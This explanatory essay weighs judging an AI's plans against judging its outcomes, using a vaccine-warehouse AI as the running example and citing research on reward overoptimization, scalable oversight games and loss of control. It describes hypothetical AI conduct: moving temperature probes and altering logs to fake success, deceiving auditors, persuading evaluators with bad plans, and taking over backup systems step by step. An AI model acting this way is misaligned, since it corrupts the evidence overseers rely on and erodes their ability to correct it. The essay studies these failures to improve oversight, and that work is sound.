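Her estimate for moving a probe starts at 0.5, below the 0.7 she gives an honest change to the compressors. Ordinary repairs then leave two probes next to the cooling coils. The bill falls and the log looks perfect both times, so she raises her estimate to 0.75. The next time the AI has to choose, moving a probe earns a higher score than the honest change.

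MONA would not have rewarded the AI for creating those false successes, but it does reward the AI for proposing the same thing again once the owner believes it works. The AI doesn't have to plan this. Another participant in the discussion described someone who tries various defences against network attacks and finds one that only disables the attack detector. If he judges by the detector, he will keep using that defence. An AI could end up in the same situation much more often because it can try more things.

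The owner can limit the damage by choosing carefully which results she learns from. Readings from her own thermometer, laboratory tests of the vaccine and results from warehouses that the AI doesn't run are safer than the AI's own logs. She should also record what evidence each success rests on, so that if she later discovers that a probe had moved, she can discard every conclusion she drew from its readings.

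### Using outcomes only for audits

The owner can use the same evidence to check her own judgment without using it to reward the AI. Whenever the AI proposes a change, she gives the proposal a final score and writes down how she expects it to affect the bill and the temperature in each aisle. Only the score goes into the AI's training. Later, a technician who doesn't depend on the AI's sensors measures the temperatures and sends some vaccine to a laboratory. The owner compares the results with her forecasts and uses any mistakes to score future proposals more accurately.

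Random checks can easily miss rare problems. Suppose she approves 200 changes in a year, and five of them let the vaccine warm up without the log showing it. If the technician investigates 20 changes at random, the chance that he investigates at least one of the five is

$$1 - \frac{180}{200}\cdot\frac{179}{199}\cdot\frac{178}{198}\cdot\frac{177}{197}\cdot\frac{176}{196} \approx 41\%.$$

He would do better to investigate every change that moves, resets or replaces a sensor, and choose the rest at random.

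Retroactively giving a change a low score because an audit revealed it was harmful would turn the audit into outcome-level feedback, and training would begin to favour whatever the technician fails to notice. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to selecting for bacteria that resist antibiotics. If the owner corrects only her future scores, she loses some information about that change, but the AI gains nothing from having deceived the technician about it.

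Even so, correcting the owner's future scores lets outcomes influence training indirectly. If the technician's measurements are consistently wrong in the same direction, she will gradually rate a bad kind of change more highly, and training will make such changes more common. This is much slower than rewarding the AI directly for a false log, because the error has to get past an independent measurement and then change her general view. A person can also write down what she learned from an audit and ask a colleague whether it makes sense. If the evaluator is a language model that the developer retrains on the audit results, finding out what the model learned may be much harder.

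Outcomes can also affect the AI when the developer uses them to choose which version to keep. If she trains ten versions and installs the one with the best audit results, she favours both versions that keep the vaccine cold and versions that fool the technician. Choosing once among ten is weak selection compared with thousands of training steps, but repeating it for every new release would make it stronger. She could reduce this problem by using one set of audits to choose a version and a separate set to test it.

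An audit finds harm only after it has happened. Farquhar and colleagues explain that fixing bad behaviour afterwards works only if someone notices it, designs a fix that doesn't break the system, and replaces the AI before serious damage occurs. The owner could probably replace the warehouse AI in a day, but she couldn't recall spoiled doses that patients had already received. She could first test such a risky plan on a shelf of expired vaccine. If the trial affects the AI's score, the AI gains by making the trial look successful, so she should check the temperature with her own thermometer.

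## Which failure grows faster as AI becomes more capable

A critic, a capped proposal and an unannounced thermometer reading may be enough to oversee the AI that runs the warehouse today. A more capable AI could consider more plans, argue for them better and find more ways to change the sensor readings. The owner should then decide how much to rely on judging plans or results according to which of these abilities first becomes too strong for her safeguards.

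### Choosing the plan that looks best

The evaluator's honest mistakes matter more as an AI considers more plans. For example, an AI might consider 100 plans whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, so the average plan is worth 0 and about two-thirds are worth between −1 and 1. The evaluator scores each plan at its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error, and the AI submits the plan with the highest score.

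| Standard deviation of her errors | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula that links the last two columns. When values and errors both average zero, a plan with score s has an expected true value of

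$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

With errors of standard deviation 1, half of the winning score is real. With errors of standard deviation 2, only a fifth is.

If the AI searches 10,000 plans instead of 100 and the errors have standard deviation 1, the top-scoring plan scores 5.45 and is worth 2.72, so both its true value and the overestimate are larger. In this model, more search never does harm, but it makes the evaluator increasingly overoptimistic. A capable AI might even make her errors matter less, if its plans differ more in quality.

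That result depends on her errors being equally large for every plan. Suppose 90 of the 100 plans are familiar and her errors on them have a standard deviation of 1, but the other ten are strange and her errors on them have a standard deviation of 4. A strange plan then gets the highest score about 88% of the time, mostly because she has overrated it, and the winning plan is worth only about 0.6 on average. If she refused to consider the strange plans, that average would be 1.75. She could also keep the strange plans and lower each score according to how unreliable it is, but only if she knows which plans she judges badly.

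### When more optimisation makes things worse

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when an AI optimises against an imperfect judge for too long. Human ratings of every answer would have been too expensive, so they treated the judgments of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of quality. They trained smaller reward models on those judgments, then optimised a language model's answers against these smaller models.

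The true score rose at first and later fell, although the smaller model's score continued to rise. When the AI submitted the best-scoring of n answers, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the AI would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model.

This curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the true score peaked at the best of 100 answers, the formula would imply that the best of about 5 million was no better than an answer picked at random. That is an extrapolation, since Gao and colleagues tested the formula only up to 60,000 answers. The decline in the true score also shows that the simple model with normal errors is incomplete, because in that model the true value can only rise.

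*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar relationship for methods that train an AI directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Larger reward models and more data both improved the true score. Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of the AI being optimised, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance and the reward model overrated it by almost the same amount. This is some evidence that a more capable AI doesn't automatically exploit a fixed evaluator more. However, the comparison covers only two small models that answered one prompt at a time and had no sensors to tamper with.

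Collecting more judgments helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much an AI can improve from M comparisons between answers. If K is the amount of optimisation, measured as d² is above, the improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the attainable improvement by only about 41%, provided K isn't the limit. Optimising further than the comparisons support risks making the AI worse.

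Aouad and colleagues tested this by treating a 70-billion-parameter model's scores as the truth and using smaller models as judges, with up to 300,000 comparisons. In their main test, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score. Growth in proportion to log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%.

A developer can train a reward model on plan scores or on outcome scores, so these results apply to both kinds of feedback and don't show which is better. They suggest that to keep up with a more capable AI, an evaluator needs better judgments or new evidence, not just more judgments of the same quality.

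### Tricks that always win

The worst mistakes may not resemble random errors. Suppose that 1 plan in 1,000 is bad but so persuasive that it always gets the highest score, and that 1 action in 10,000 defeats the sensors and always produces a perfect measured result. The AI tries 100 plans or 100 actions. Suppose also that with a more capable AI, persuasive bad plans are three times as common and sensor-defeating actions are 100 times as common.

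| | Rate before | Chance of at least one in 100 tries | Rate after | Chance of at least one in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive bad plan | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 3 in 1,000 | 26% |
| Action that defeats the sensors | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 100 | 63% |

Persuasion is the bigger danger before the change, and tampering is the bigger danger after it. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the starting rates or how fast either grows with capability, and the ranking depends on both. If the rate of persuasive bad plans grew thirtyfold and the rate of tampering only threefold, the chances would be 95% for persuasion and 3% for tampering. Tampering starts out ten times rarer in this example, so it overtakes persuasion only if its rate grows more than ten times as much.

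The amount of harm each trick does also matters. With errors of standard deviation 1, choosing the best of 100 honest options gains 1.77 on average. If there is a 9.5% chance that a trick wins instead, the trick must be worth about −17 to cancel that gain. At 26% it must be worth about −5, and at 63% about −1. An AI that finds tricks reliably can therefore make selection worthless even if each trick does only moderate harm.

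Both rates can also rise during training, which reinforces any trick that wins.

### Why tampering might grow faster

Longer tasks give an AI more chances to set up a hack. A task with 10 steps has 45 pairs in which the earlier step could prepare for the later one, and a task with 100 steps has 4,950. Very few of these pairs would be useful for tampering, but the number of opportunities grows much faster than the number of steps.

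METR estimates that the 50% time horizon, the length of tasks an AI can complete half the time, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster from 2024. The horizon measures how many hours the tasks take humans, not how many steps the AI takes, so it is only an indirect guide to how many opportunities an AI has to tamper.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) summarises two more direct findings by other researchers. SpecBench, a test of AI programmers, compares how often their programs pass tests the AI can see with how often they pass tests it can't. The gap grew steeply with task length. An earlier study of misspecified rewards found that more capable agents earned more reward while doing worse at the real task, with a sharp drop in true performance once capability passed a threshold. If tampering has such a threshold, years of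 untampered sensor readings are weak evidence about what the next AI will do.

Developers also tend to give a more capable AI more access. A system that only answers questions can't move a temperature probe, but one that manages the warehouse network, orders equipment and hires technicians could affect the probes, the log and the people who check them.

A single successful act of tampering can also produce many good scores. If the AI alters the program that writes the log, it gets a good score every month until someone notices. A misleading proposal produces only one good score, and the AI has to mislead the owner again to get another.

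However, owners can improve their sensors much more easily than their own judgment. Once an engineer has sealed a probe or sent its readings by a separate route, that improvement remains in place for the next AI, and the owner can buy more protection as the stakes rise.

### Why plan judgment might fail first

An AI needs access to tamper with a sensor or a log, and its owner can deny that access. But it can mislead her about a plan with only the words in the proposal she asks it to write. AI already persuades people in conversation better than coached debating champions do, so its ability to persuade doesn't have to grow much to become a problem.

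The effects of longer plans are also harder to predict, even when the AI is honest. If the evaluator has a 99% chance of correctly predicting the effect of each step, and a single mistake ruins her forecast, she will be right about 90% of the time for a ten-step plan but only about 37% of the time for a hundred-step plan. Real mistakes may cancel out or do little harm, but they can also compound, because a wrong prediction about one step gives her a false starting point for the next.

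More capable systems will probably also propose stranger plans, which is most of the reason for using them. As the earlier example with ten strange plans shows, an evaluator can choose a bad plan without being fooled by a clever argument if the plans she understands least are also the most likely to get the highest score.

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of ways to train AI with less human feedback, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe that human evaluation becomes more expensive as an AI's reasoning gets longer. Once tasks approach the limits of human expertise, people may need a model's help even to find the errors. A developer can shorten each step until someone can judge it, as the MONA team recommends, but this gives up more of the AI's ability.

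The two arguments fit different uses of AI. An AI that only gives advice has few sensors to attack, so persuasion is likely to be the first serious problem. For an AI that runs a warehouse for months and controls its own logs, tampering may grow faster, especially if ordinary reinforcement learning rewards early steps for later results. Many systems will have opportunities for both. Researchers haven't yet compared how fast the two failures grow in one experiment. They could train a series of increasingly capable models on the same tasks, some with plan scores and some with outcome scores, while keeping a measure of true value that none of the models can influence.

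### Evaluators can improve too

Either failure could shrink if evaluators improve as fast as the AI they judge. Christiano defended this possibility in a December 2022 written exchange with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Alfour imagined people and a supervising AI who can judge plans lasting up to a day. The planning AI then learns to plan years ahead, and the supervisors approve a plan it recommends that will go wrong much later.

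Christiano asked how the planning AI had learned to plan years ahead without ever having carried out a plan that long. Perhaps it had learned to reason in more steps, or to make better predictions. Whatever the answer, he expected the same mechanism could help the supervising AI foresee a plan's consequences.

In the simple design they discussed, the planner and the supervisor are parts of the same model and learn from the same experience, including the results of any tool the planner uses. A person can ask the supervisor, for example, how turning on a machine will affect the temperature of a room. She uses the answers to score the planner's proposals, and she also scores the answers for accuracy. The supervisor's answers only have to be at least as accurate as the planner's implicit beliefs.

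Alfour replied that the planner might learn by experimenting in the real world, for instance by trying techniques it found online. Christiano answered that the supervisor would learn from the same experiments. Alfour then worried that the planner would gradually become part of a larger system of tools and other AIs, and that its supervisors could no longer follow the system's effects. Christiano thought Alfour had moved the problem to the next system without explaining why that system would be harder to align.

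Christiano is right that anyone who predicts the failure of plan judgment should explain why planning would improve faster than supervision. One plausible explanation is that a developer can often tell whether the planner completed a task, but she must judge the accuracy of the supervisor's forecast for a ten-year plan long before she can check it. If she finds reassuring answers more convincing, training will favour them. Christiano was most concerned with cases in which the planner has information that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers.

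A planner and a supervisor that share a model can also have the same blind spots. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

### How far a weaker overseer falls behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the ability of both sides. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to catch or stop misbehaviour and a Houdini tries to get away with it. Each model got a separate rating for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

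$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The last column below gives the Guard's estimated success when its general rating is 400 points below the Houdini's. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent would be expected to score about 9%.

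| Game | The Guard's job | Role that improves faster with general ability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly eliminating them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guard | 9.4% |

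The estimates allow the Guard to work in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next Guard. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing, even though it makes Debate look much safer than the rest.

If both ratings rise in a straight line with general ability, the Houdini's advantage in a single stage is

$$E_H - E_G = c + m_H\,\Delta + (m_H - m_G)\,g.$$

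Here g is the Guard's general rating, Δ is how far the Houdini's general rating exceeds it, m_H and m_G are the slopes of the two lines, and c is a constant. A wider gap always hurts the Guard. But if the gap stays the same and the Guard's line is steeper, oversight gets easier as both models improve. That supports Christiano's argument in three of the four games, as long as developers keep the gap from widening.

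Backdoor Code is the game most like judging a plan, since the Guard has to find a problem by reading. It is also the only game where the Houdini's rating rises faster than the Guard's. However, more capable Houdinis did better mainly because their backdoors worked more often. The backdoors that worked weren't any harder to spot.

These results come from models released by early 2025, and the researchers told the models to misbehave instead of training them to. The games are also simplified, and none lets the Houdini interfere with a measurement of what really happened, so the figures can't show whether tampering grows faster than persuasion.

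### A judge who has read everything

Sometimes a better judge doesn't help because it lacks the necessary facts. Park and Choi tried to separate this problem from that of a weak judge. They had an AI repeatedly edit a website's signup pages to attract more signups, and varied only how the system decided whether to keep each edit. One version relied on the AI's own claims. In another, a stronger model judged each edit after reading the files, the changes and its own earlier decisions. A third kept an edit only if it increased signups among simulated users.

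| Who decided | Edits kept that failed to increase signups | Signups at the end (33.3 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's own claims | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read everything | 44% | 86.7 |
| The simulated signups | 0% | 113.0 |

The AI claimed every edit was an improvement. The stronger model often kept changes that sounded sensible, such as adding customer praise, but made the page larger and reduced signups. The same model kept no useless edits in a separate task where the judge could check success by reading the page, for example by counting the required parts of a form.

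Park and Choi conclude that the judge was limited more by its access to information than by its own quality. Their experiment is too weak to establish this, because it is a draft pilot study with one AI model, three runs per arrangement and six edits per run. The 44% is four edits out of nine. The judge kept 63% of the good edits and 40% of the others, but with only 18 edits, that difference could easily be luck.

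The researchers also changed their measure of error after registering their plans. They originally planned to count only edits that left signups exactly unchanged, which would have given zero errors in all three arrangements. The new measure also counts edits that reduced signups, which is more sensible. The paper also contradicts itself about whether the AI proposed fewer bad edits when decisions were based on the simulated signups.

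The 0% for simulated signups isn't a finding, because that version could keep only edits that increased them. The researchers also wrote the rules for how the simulated users responded, and the judge couldn't have learned those rules by reading. They sealed the simulator off from the AI, so the study provides no evidence about tampering.

Regardless of the experiment, better judgment can extract more from the available evidence, but someone may have to measure what that evidence doesn't show. For example, even an excellent refrigeration engineer can't tell from a proposal whether someone has left the loading door open. As plans become more unusual, evaluators will need more measurements, which will give the AI more to gain by corrupting them.

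One edit in Park and Choi's study shows the opposite danger. The AI removed a step that asked new users to confirm their email addresses. Signups rose, so the test with simulated users would have favored keeping the change. The judge rejected it because it would only add unverified accounts. The study counted the rejection as a mistake, but a real business might well have agreed with the judge.

### Matching the feedback to the task

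In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management scholar William Ouchi studied a similar choice in companies. Managers can supervise what employees do or measure what they produce. To supervise behaviour, managers need to understand how the work leads to the result, as they do in a tin-can factory. Measuring output requires a good measure, such as a boutique's sales figures, but the manager doesn't need to know exactly what makes a salesperson successful.

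The same two questions apply to an AI, except that a measure has to stay accurate when the AI would benefit from corrupting it.

| | The evaluator understands how the plan works | She doesn't understand how it works |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't corrupt a good measure of the result | Either kind of feedback, for example for a new thermostat setting in a room with an independent probe | Outcome-level feedback, for example for an unusual move in Go |
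| She has no such measure | Plan-level feedback, for example for a proposal to move the only temperature probe | Neither, for example for a complete redesign of vaccine distribution over ten years |

Some tasks don't fit into one cell. The owner may understand the cooling system but not the software that controls it, and the electricity bill may be accurate while the temperature log is not. She would then do better to divide the task and use different feedback for each part.

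Greater capability can also move a task from one cell to another. The owner loses a reliable measure if the AI learns to alter a log, and she loses her understanding of the process if it starts proposing plans she can't follow. Both changes move tasks towards the cell where neither kind of feedback works. Better sensors and evaluators move tasks the other way, so the owner's position depends on how quickly she improves them and how quickly the AI improves.

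Ouchi used a research laboratory as his example of work that managers can neither measure well nor fully understand. He argued that companies handle such work by choosing people carefully and relying on shared values, so that scientists want to do good work even when nobody can check it. A developer can't yet rely on this with AI, because to know that training had given the AI the right values, she would have to judge its behaviour, which she can no longer do.

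She has more practical options. She could break the ten-year redesign into changes that people can understand, or pay for an independent test of vaccine potency at each clinic. She could also try the redesign in one district first. If none of these is possible, a high score from either kind of evaluator is a poor reason to go ahead.

### Harm that later feedback can't undo

Trying a plan before judging it is only useful if the owner can recover from failure. Outcome-level feedback teaches an AI to avoid a mistake only after the mistake has had consequences. This is acceptable for a compressor schedule that wastes $50 of electricity. If the AI spoils a warehouse of vaccine, the low score may protect other warehouses, but it comes too late for that stock. If the AI does something that permanently prevents people from correcting it, they may not be able to use the low score at all.

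Engels and colleagues give a formula for risks like this last one. Suppose there is an independent probability p of permanently losing control in each period. The chance of still being in control after n periods is (1 − p)ⁿ, and it falls to one-half after

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\log(1/2)}{\log(1-p)}$$

periods. If p is 1% a month, that takes 69 months. An evaluator who stops half of the dangerous plans in advance lowers p to 0.5% and extends it to 138 months, while one who stops nine in ten extends it to 693 months, or about 58 years. Even a mediocre judge of plans can therefore be valuable when the harm is permanent. Allowing the AI to attempt such plans half as often also doubles the time.

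Judging outcomes can still help before the disaster. If an AI makes small, recoverable mistakes for the same reasons that it would make a permanent one, penalising the small mistakes may lower p. But if it behaves well only while people can correct it, it will have learned nothing from the earlier scores about how to behave once they can't. This is close to Byrnes's worry about an AI whose first real chance to escape is unlike anything in its training.

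A developer can require approval for irreversible actions without using that approval as a training score. The AI could learn routine refrigeration from independently measured results, while a person would have to approve any plan to discard stock, disconnect the backup cooling or change who can shut the AI down. If rejected plans don't lower the AI's score, training is less likely to make its proposals more persuasive. But the AI also doesn't learn to propose fewer bad plans, so the person may have to reject the same kind repeatedly.

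Advance approval also depends on recognising which actions are irreversible. A dangerous plan might consist of many steps that each look easy to undo, such as moving backup systems one at a time onto a network the AI controls. The owner should therefore check whether she could restore the old arrangement after the whole series, and test this by switching back before she lets the AI move the last system.
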